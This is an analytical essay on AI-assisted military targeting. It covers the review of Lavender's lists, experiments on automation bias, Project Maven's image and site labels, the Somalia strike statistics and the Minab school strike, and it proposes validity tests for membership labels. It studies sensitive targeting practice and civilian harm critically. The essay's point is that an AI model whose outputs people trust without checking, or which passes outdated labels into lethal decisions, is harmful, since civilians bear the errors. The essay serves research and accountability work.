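Several officers said that after the sample, reviewers of suspected junior militants had to check only that the person was a man. Reviewers could often tell this from a voice. The army believed that the armed wings had no female members, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," said B., who said he had "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval. An assessment of the expected harm to civilians followed this check.

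Wolf writes that a human reviewer can either re-examine the data the software used and judge whether the result seems right, or check a feature the software has not used. Checking a person's sex is the second kind of check. This can reveal that a militant's phone has passed to his wife, but not that it has passed to his son or brother, which B. called a common error. Even if reviewers do this check carefully, they will accept every man the software has listed by mistake.

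The Israeli military rejects this account and says an analyst must examine each target independently. In a footnote citing The Washington Post, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also calls reports that operators had only seconds to decide probably incorrect, and attributes the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If this is right, the choice of threshold mattered more than the length of the review.

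The two accounts may differ partly because the military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. B. also said that reviewers checked more at first and stopped when the system kept "getting it right". Only records of how long reviews took and how many recommendations reviewers rejected could show which account is closer to normal practice.

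Long target lists create an incentive to keep reviews short. One person working eight-hour shifts can check 10,000 names in about seven shifts at 20 seconds each, but needs more than 400 shifts at 20 minutes each. Another officer defended the short check by saying that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant.

### Experiments with reviewers

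A longer review helps only if reviewers are prepared to disagree with the software. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on software too much. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

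*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found very strong automation bias in two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

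When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their identification 65.1% of the time when a machine showed its answer in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

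The participants had good reason to be unsure, since they were trying to recall an image they had barely seen and had nothing to check it against. They were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The researchers suggest that having people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice might reduce overtrust. That alone may not be enough, because participants in both experiments committed to an answer before receiving the robot's advice.

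In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested people with more relevant training, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, in ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which could be wrong, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

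The cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, compared with 23% for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The public's switching did not vary significantly with either factor. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

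Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice, whatever their training in AI.

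*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested whether labels on a video screen affect decisions to shoot. Officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and had to decide whether to shoot. The clips carried a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other cadets.

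The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Overall, the cadets decided correctly 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with poor footage. In the blurred clips with the camera and rifle, they did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). The object the stranger carried mattered far more. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers estimated from their model that the chance of a correct decision was 94% with the rifle but 32% with the camera, which had an unusual shape.

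This is weaker evidence against automation bias than it looks. The second round had only 27 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also planted mistakes in the labels, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. A reviewer whose system is usually right has fewer mistakes to notice. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which fits B.'s account of people checking less as their confidence grew.

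The three studies differ less than their main results suggest. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger and mostly ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to rely on and mostly gave in. Someone reviewing a name on a target list is probably closer to Holbrook's participants, because membership of an armed group cannot be seen on a screen. But a reviewer with a full file and enough time has much more to go on than those participants did.

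In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a correct answer, such as an enemy symbol, a wing shape or a rifle. The results therefore show how well people catch label errors. To catch an error in the definition, participants would have to question the researchers' decision about what counted as correct.

### Reviewing a list of 10,000

Suppose a target recommendation system in the invented territory produces a list of 10,000 people: 6,000 fighters, 3,000 employees of the administration and 1,000 others. The official definition of "operative" covers everyone on the armed group's payroll. The list is 90% correct by that definition, but only 60% of the people on it are fighters.

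The reviewers open every file, remove 700 of the 1,000 others and keep all the fighters. They also keep all the employees, because each file confirms that the person is on the payroll. The remaining list of 9,300 names is 96.8% correct under the wide definition (9,000 names) and 64.5% correct under the narrow definition, which covers only fighters (6,000 names).

| | Names left | Correct under the wide definition | Correct under the narrow definition |
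|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 10,000 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Reviewers apply the wide definition and catch 70% of errors | 9,300 | 96.8% | 64.5% |
| Reviewers apply the wide definition and catch every error | 9,000 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Reviewers apply the narrow definition and catch 70% of errors | 7,200 | 95.8% | 83.3% |

These reviewers have caught 70% of the mistakes as their instructions define them, but only 17.5% of the non-fighters on the list (700 of 4,000). Better training or more time could raise the narrow figure to 66.7% at most. Reviewers who applied the narrow definition would exceed 66.7% by catching just over a quarter of the non-fighters. Their work would be harder, because they could check a payroll to see who is an employee but would have no comparable record of who fights. They would probably also reject some real fighters.

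The choice of definition also affects whether more review seems worthwhile. After the review, 300 mistakes remain under the wide definition and 3,300 under the narrow one. A further precaution that halved the mistakes would therefore spare 150 people under the wide definition and 1,650 under the narrow one. A commander who weighs civilian benefit against military disadvantage, as Wolf describes, could reasonably reject the precaution if it would spare 150 people but have to accept it if it would spare 1,650.

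## How labels on images, buildings and sites are made and kept up to date

A reviewer who opens the file on a building, as with the file on a person, mostly reads labels they did not write. Some come from image-recognition software, which marks a shape in a picture as a truck or a hangar. Others come from databases in which analysts recorded, sometimes decades ago, what a site is for. American planners see both kinds in the Maven Smart System.

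### Labelling images

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could help watch its drone video. Shabibi (2026) describes the project's early years in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation that Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published jointly with The Intercept. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests about its involvement. The software company Palantir replaced it and supplied the platform, while contractors trained models on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery.

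Training an image model starts with a list of object classes. Maven had 38 of them in July 2017, according to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it. Annotators draw a box around each object in the images and choose a class for it, and the model learns to do the same on new images. The model can assign only the classes on the list, so it will label an ambulance as a "truck" or a "van" if the list has no class for ambulances.

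Annotators also need instructions for unclear cases, such as a blurred figure who could be an adult or a child. Mistaking one for the other can lead to a death. In 2018 an American task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult male, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). A Pentagon investigation found that the unit had followed standard procedures.

When a figure is too blurred to classify, the instructions can tell annotators to guess, to skip it or to use a broader class such as "person". A guess leaves no record of the doubt, and neither does labelling every police officer "operative" or "other". Skipping trains the model to ignore blurred figures, because standard training methods treat everything outside a labelled box as background. A broader class records the doubt, but annotators can use one only if the label list includes it.

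In 2018, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a Pentagon innovation office released xView, a public collection of satellite images. It contains about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, including "cement mixer", "aircraft hangar" and "damaged building". No class distinguishes a school from a barracks, and adding one would be difficult because labellers can seldom tell from a picture of a roof what people do inside.

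Annotators' pay and training vary widely. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used gig workers to label images for Maven, some of whom earned as little as a dollar an hour and apparently did not know what the work was for. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a labelling program worth about $700 million. Better-paid annotators probably draw more accurate boxes, but they still can't tell from a video frame which side a truck driver is on.

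A model's performance also depends on where its images come from. Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, their detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%. These figures come from journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). "Detection accuracy" might mean the share of real objects that the models found or the share of their boxes that were right. A low figure would mean that the models missed real trucks under the first definition, or that they marked trucks that did not exist under the second.

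### From "vehicle" to threat

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the military's surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 meters away, two farm laborers were driving their friend Barakat home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

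The software correctly labeled the object a vehicle. A test of Maven's accuracy would count this detection as a success, and an impressive one, because people had overlooked the vehicle. Somebody presumably added the second label, "threat", because of where the vehicle was and what was happening nearby. Annotators had not drawn boxes around threats, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had written down what made a passing vehicle a threat.

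The commander's reason for attacking is not publicly known. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The commander might have given the same order if a soldier had spotted the vehicle, and a commander has good reason to want to know about nearby vehicles during a raid.

Still, the software changed which vehicles people had to judge. The human observers missed this one, so without the software nobody would have had to decide whether it was dangerous. Better detection alone would not have protected Barakat. It brings more civilians to a commander's attention, and their survival then depends on a judgment that the image model does not make.

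### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's software also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed, according to Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, which allowed Shabibi to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the last row of this table follows:

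| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

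Other changes could also explain the rise in strikes. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The looser rules already applied for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of either the rules or the software.

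Adjusting for the number of strikes would not solve the problem, because one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets. If the software led to more strikes, it caused some of the additional deaths, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and the article acknowledges that firm conclusions are close to impossible. For the same reason, the figures can't disprove Palantir's claim that Maven's technology helps protect civilians, but they don't support it either.

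The count of civilian deaths also depends on which reports qualify. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that American forces have confirmed or whose reporting Airwars rates as at least fair. That is fewer than the 104 in Shabibi's four years, so the before-and-after comparison probably includes weaker reports. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the campaign.

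### Labelling sites by function

Image models can find a moving truck, but planners mostly learn about fixed sites from databases. The main American one is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. Each entry has an identification number and a code for the facility's function, so a planner can call up every naval base in a region without reading the reports behind each entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

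*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how planners reuse such labels. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that analysts have built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. Before a campaign, planners choose fixed targets from the list, and reviewers look at them again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems wrong, the reviewers can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes.

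Comparing old and new images is the best way to discover that a site has changed and its label is outdated, but reviewers request the comparison only if they already suspect a problem. A reviewer who sees a single old image labeled "naval facility" has little reason to request one.

Small yearly changes can make many of a database's labels wrong over time. Suppose that a database holds 1,000 military sites, all correctly labelled at first, and that each year 1% of those still in military use turn civilian. If nobody updates the entries, 10 labels will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. Striking every site on the list at that point would have a precision of about 90%. Software tested against the same database would still score 100%, because its recommendations and the test would share the outdated labels. If analysts rechecked every site every two years on a rolling schedule,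 only about 10 labels would be wrong at any time.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, as parents were hurrying there to take their children home. The Associated Press called it the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

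The fullest account of how it happened is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes it. American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. But in commercial satellite images, the school's separate entrances and the walls between it and the neighboring base appear finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

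Reports differ on the label. The Los Angeles Times says the building was classified as a "naval facility", according to The Decoder. This fits Bloomberg's account if the base belonged to the Guard's navy. But one person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post in March that the building had been identified as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's headline, the analyst recorded that the site was a school, while Torpey mentions only remarks about changes. The tool was not linked to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and the note never reached the people who prepared the strike. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

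Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The planners' images were seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. That would date them to around 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared. If so, the images already showed the evidence, and somebody needed to look at them without assuming that they showed a base.

The missiles were accurate. TribLive reported that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, reviewed satellite images of the damage and concluded that the school and the other buildings had taken "picture perfect" hits. Bryant, who has criticized the Trump administration, thought the most likely explanation was that the military had misidentified the target. Suchman draws this distinction between hitting the designated target and knowing what the target is.

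Airwars (2026) has published the best-documented count of the dead. It identified at least 157 by name, partly by reconstructing family trees, and recorded at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 dead. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The differences are small for an attack of this size and do not affect the explanation of the strike.

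The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that American missiles had hit it. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon review had been nearly complete for months by then, but O'Connor reported on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

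### What AI contributed to the strike

Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the mistake. They said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because newer satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

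Bloomberg's sources agree that the bad label came first, but they say the software contributed more to what followed. Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace left less time for additional confirmation. No member of the military's civilian-protection teams, which had lost most of their staff, reviewed the site before the launch.

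Some users at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality.

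Palantir's reply and the officials' criticism can both be true. A system that passes labels along as designed can still make people less careful if they believe it checks them. The analysts who kept the database may have assumed that someone would verify each site before a strike, while planners may have assumed that the software or the analysts had already done so. An incorrect label can then go uncorrected without anyone breaking a rule. Target vetting was an optional step for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.

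It is less clear what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says instead that Claude scanned and summarized documents, while Maven suggested possible targets. About 1,000 targets were also struck that day, so the earlier reports may have credited Claude with the output of the whole process. None of these accounts traces the school's label, or the decision to strike the school, to Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer has since said that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

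According to all the published accounts, therefore, AI did not create the error. The best-supported criticism is that people trusted the software to do a check it did not do. But the evidence for this comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished review, and some of them may have had a reason to shift blame from Central Command to a contractor.

### Old labels and lost corrections

The error at Minab came from an outdated label, not a disputed definition. An elementary school in ordinary use is not a military objective under either the narrow or the wide reading of the law. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. The label was probably accurate when the building was part of the base. Then walls divided the compound in two, and both halves kept the old label.

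An error of this kind should be much easier to correct than the misclassification of the water-office clerk, because someone can find it by looking, without lawyers having to settle anything first. An analyst did look, seven years before the strike, but the observation still had to get from the analyst's tool into the official database, and from there into target lists that planners had already drawn from it. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, according to the Los Angeles Times, so someone has to copy corrections from them by hand.

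Copies make an old label look better supported than it is. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, summarizes media reports that Maven took the wrong classification from an American database. A planner who sees "naval facility" both on Maven's screen and in the database may think that two sources agree, when one has copied the other.

The incentives also favor adding targets over removing them. Commanders notice when a list is too short, but an entry that should have been removed causes no problems until someone strikes the site. Before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets within weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

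Palantir added some checks after Minab. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and that this has already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Checks like these might well have caught the school, because its label conflicted with a website, a map and a wall, but they would find no such conflict in the clerk's records.

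## Testing whether a label measures the category it names

A satellite image cannot show whether the water-office clerk belongs to an armed group in the sense that would make him a lawful target. Membership is a construct, a quality that people have to infer because they cannot observe it directly. Psychologists and political scientists have measured constructs such as intelligence and ideology for decades, and have developed tests of whether a measurement captures the construct it is named after.

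### Constructs and assumptions

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these tests to research on software for decisions about people. They separate a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into something people can record or compute. For example, some American health-care providers use software to pick the patients who would benefit most from an extra-care program. The software's designers assumed that these patients have the greatest needs, and that patients with the greatest needs cost the most to treat. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were just as ill. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black.

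A payroll definition of "operative" rests on similar assumptions. Let m be 1 for a resident who belongs to the legal category, p be 1 for a resident whom the armed group pays, and r be 1 for a resident whom the records show as paid. A military that takes its labels from the records assumes that

m = p and p = r

The second equation fails for the baker who shares a fighter's name because of a label error, and the first fails for the clerk because of a definition error. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes testing a model on labels held back from the same dataset as common practice, but this kind of test checks neither equation.

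Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish arguments about what a construct means from arguments about how to measure it. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true, and other researchers proved that no such program can be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. The two sides disagreed about what fairness means, much as the Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree about what membership means. Testing can't settle such a dispute, but it can establish whether a label matches the meaning a military says it has adopted.

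Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this approach to the evaluation of generative AI. They recommend first defining the broad concept explicitly, with observable signs, then building instruments such as annotators' instructions and classifiers, and only then taking measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, which leaves annotators to supply the definition themselves. If the anonymous source on Lavender's training was right that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely, the team also skipped the explicit definition.

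### How often AI developers run such tests

Developers of language models regularly measure constructs when they rank their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same article often coded it differently.

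In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. One of these, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Companies that release models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

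A benchmark whose name misdescribes what it measures misleads customers and researchers, but they can download the questions and check. Outsiders can't inspect a target recommendation system this way, so its developers would have to test the labels themselves or give someone else access to do it.

### Eight tests of a membership label

Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven of validity. For a classifier of armed-group membership, the tests might look like this:

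| Test | Evidence to gather | Sign of failure | Possible before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ratings of the same people in different months | Ratings change although roles have not | Yes |
| Face validity | Opinions of people who know the group and the territory | Implausible names or totals | Yes, on a trial list |
| Content validity | A comparison of the definition and features with the legal test | The definition covers clerks, or no feature reflects what people do | Yes |
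| Convergent validity | A membership list from a different kind of source | Little overlap | Yes, if such a list exists |
| Discriminant validity | Ratings of known civilians who have contact with the group | They score as high as fighters | Yes |
| Predictive validity | Later events outside the model's data, such as captures of armed men | High ratings do not forecast them | Only with records of earlier fighting |
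| Hypothesis validity | Established facts about the group | The list contradicts them | Mostly |
| Consequential validity | Effects of the label on people and on later data | The label causes unacceptable harm or distorts its own evidence | Only in part |

**Reliability.** Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teaching quality that gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A membership rating would have the same fault if it rose whenever people fled their homes. In his book, the Unit 8200 commander treats frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious, but a source told +972 Magazine that "in war, Palestinians change phones all the time". Developers could score the same residents on data from before and after an earlier round of fighting and check any ratings that jumped.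 A jump would not prove a fault, because some of the residents may really have joined the group in between.

A bad definition can easily produce high agreement between analysts. Caban (2026) writes of AI evaluation in *Measurement Without Validity*: "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Two analysts will nearly always agree on whether the clerk is on the payroll, but they will often disagree on whether a man has a combat function. An office that cares mainly about consistency therefore has a reason to prefer the payroll definition.

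**Face validity** is a check for results that look absurd. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender marked some minors because being over 17 was not a condition. Armed groups do recruit boys, so a 16-year-old on the list isn't necessarily a mistake, but someone reviewing a trial list should ask about him. Passing this check means little, because a list of everyone on a group's payroll would consist largely of adults with real ties to the group and would look reasonable.

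To assess content validity, reviewers compare the definition and the features with the legal category, which should reveal any definition error. They need to know which reading of the law the military has adopted before they can check whether the features cover everything that matters under that reading and nothing else. Under the Red Cross test, they would look for features that reflect a person's part in the fighting, and would find none in a list of chat groups, phone changes and addresses. Last, they examine how the features combine. If Lavender's rating counted incriminating features, as Wolf suggests it may have, it treated them all as equally important. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, regards such choices as acts of governance because they determine who belongs in a category, even when the people making them consider them technical.

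**Convergent validity** is the degree to which two measurements of the same construct agree. Agreement is weak evidence if both measurements share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other programs that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. A model trained on payroll employees would similarly agree with the payroll. A shared method can also produce agreement. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks for the same concept did. When they estimated both effects together, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

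One test of a label comes from a 1959 design by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, in which researchers measure several constructs, each by several methods. A military could identify both fighters and administration employees, once from phone data and once from informants' reports. The phone-based ratings for fighters should agree better with the informants' list of fighters than with the phone-based ratings for employees. If they don't, the ratings probably reflect the phone habits of people connected to the administration.

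A membership rating has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't also measure something else, such as kinship or journalism. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the people Lavender wrongly flagged included militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once been an operative's. Developers could score a few hundred known civilians of each kind before using the system. Relatives may reasonably score higher than strangers, because fighters may recruit their brothers, but ratings far higher than the share of relatives found on investigation to be members would be a warning sign.

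**Predictive validity.** In his 2023 lecture, "Colonel Yoav" said Unit 8200's system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads during the fighting of May 2021. A few successes are weak evidence unless we know how many other people scored as high. A better test would record everyone's ratings before a round of fighting, then compare them with a list of men captured carrying weapons. The captures would have to come from operations that did not use the ratings, because otherwise the ratings would partly determine who was caught.

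Because the army believed that the armed wings had no female members, it could also have easily estimated error by counting the women its reviewers rejected. Suppose that reviewers of 10,000 names reject 200 women, and that mix-ups over phones affect men and women equally often. About 200 men are then on the list because of similar mix-ups. The real number of mistakes would be higher, because policemen and firefighters listed by mistake are mostly men, and a count of women would miss them. This test works only if the model has not used sex as a feature. The published accounts don't mention any count of rejected women.

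**Consequential validity.** The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the effects of using a measurement belong to its validity, because they change the thing it measures. When school districts used test scores to judge teachers, teachers taught to the test, and the scores became a worse measure of their teaching. Jacobs concedes that these effects do not obviously belong under validity, since considering them involves judging which effects are acceptable. Consequential validity is hard to test in targeting because a military cannot observe the effects of a new label before using it, though it can learn from earlier campaigns how police officers react to air strikes on police stations.

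### The 90% check of Lavender

The reported check compared Lavender's output for several hundred names with people's judgment. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the protocol afterwards was that even when an officer wasn't sure the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". The meaning of that assurance depended on whether the checkers had counted affiliation with Hamas or membership of its military wing, which is unclear from the magazine's account.

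The invented list of 10,000 people shows how much this matters. It contains 6,000 fighters, 3,000 employees of the administration and 1,000 others. Suppose that checkers draw 500 names at random and that the sample happens to match the list exactly. They find 450 people affiliated with the group, of whom 300 are fighters. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

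| Question for the checkers | "Yes" among 500 | Estimate from 500 | Estimate from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person affiliated with the group? | 450 | 90%, ± 2.6 points | 90%, ± 1.3 points |
| Is this person a fighter? | 300 | 60%, ± 4.3 points | 60%, ± 2.1 points |

Quadrupling the sample would halve both margins of error, and checking all 10,000 files would eliminate them, but neither would reduce the 30-point gap between the estimates.

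A commander who has only the first answer can calculate how much depends on the second. If a share s of the affiliated people are not fighters, the precision for fighters is 0.9 × (1 − s). On the invented list, s is one third, so the precision is 60%. It stays above 80% only if s is below 11%. The commander can then ask the intelligence staff whether more than one in nine of the affiliated people do no fighting.

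The reported check also sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, so it gave no information about the fighters Lavender had missed. Adding a random sample of everyone else would not have helped much. In the invented territory, 4,000 fighters remain among the 990,000 people not on the list, and 500 random files would contain about two of them. Checkers would do better to sample heavily from people who scored just below the threshold.

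It is also not known what evidence the checkers used. If they looked at the same calls and contacts as the software, they may have repeated its mistakes. They presumably also knew that the software had selected every name they checked. A more informative check would include names from below the threshold, without showing the checkers which names those were. The checkers would answer both questions from the table, with "cannot tell" as an option.

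### Why a strike seldom settles who was a fighter

One might expect a military to learn from its strikes, by finding out afterwards whether the dead were fighters. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Luke Guerdan and colleagues, describes why records of this kind mislead. The framework traces how a past decision, the recorded outcome and the outcome people care about affect one another, and it identifies five sources of bias. Each has a counterpart in targeting:

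- Measurement error: the record differs systematically from the category it stands for. Soldiers might record a dead man as a fighter because he was near one.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome. A strike can destroy the phone, papers and witnesses that would have revealed a man's role, and it can drive a surviving policeman into the armed wing.
- Selective labels: staff observe an outcome only after one of the possible decisions. Courts learn whether defendants reoffend on bail only if judges release them, and a military seldom investigates people it did not attack.
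- Selection bias: earlier decisions favored certain people. If an air force mostly hit men whom it could locate at home, its records contain few men who kept moving.
- Confounding: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. An informer's tip might lead to a strike and later serve as proof that the dead man was a fighter.

Selective labels are a particular problem for a target recommendation system. If nobody investigates residents with low ratings, the fighters among them stay labeled as civilians in the data, no matter how often developers retrain the model.

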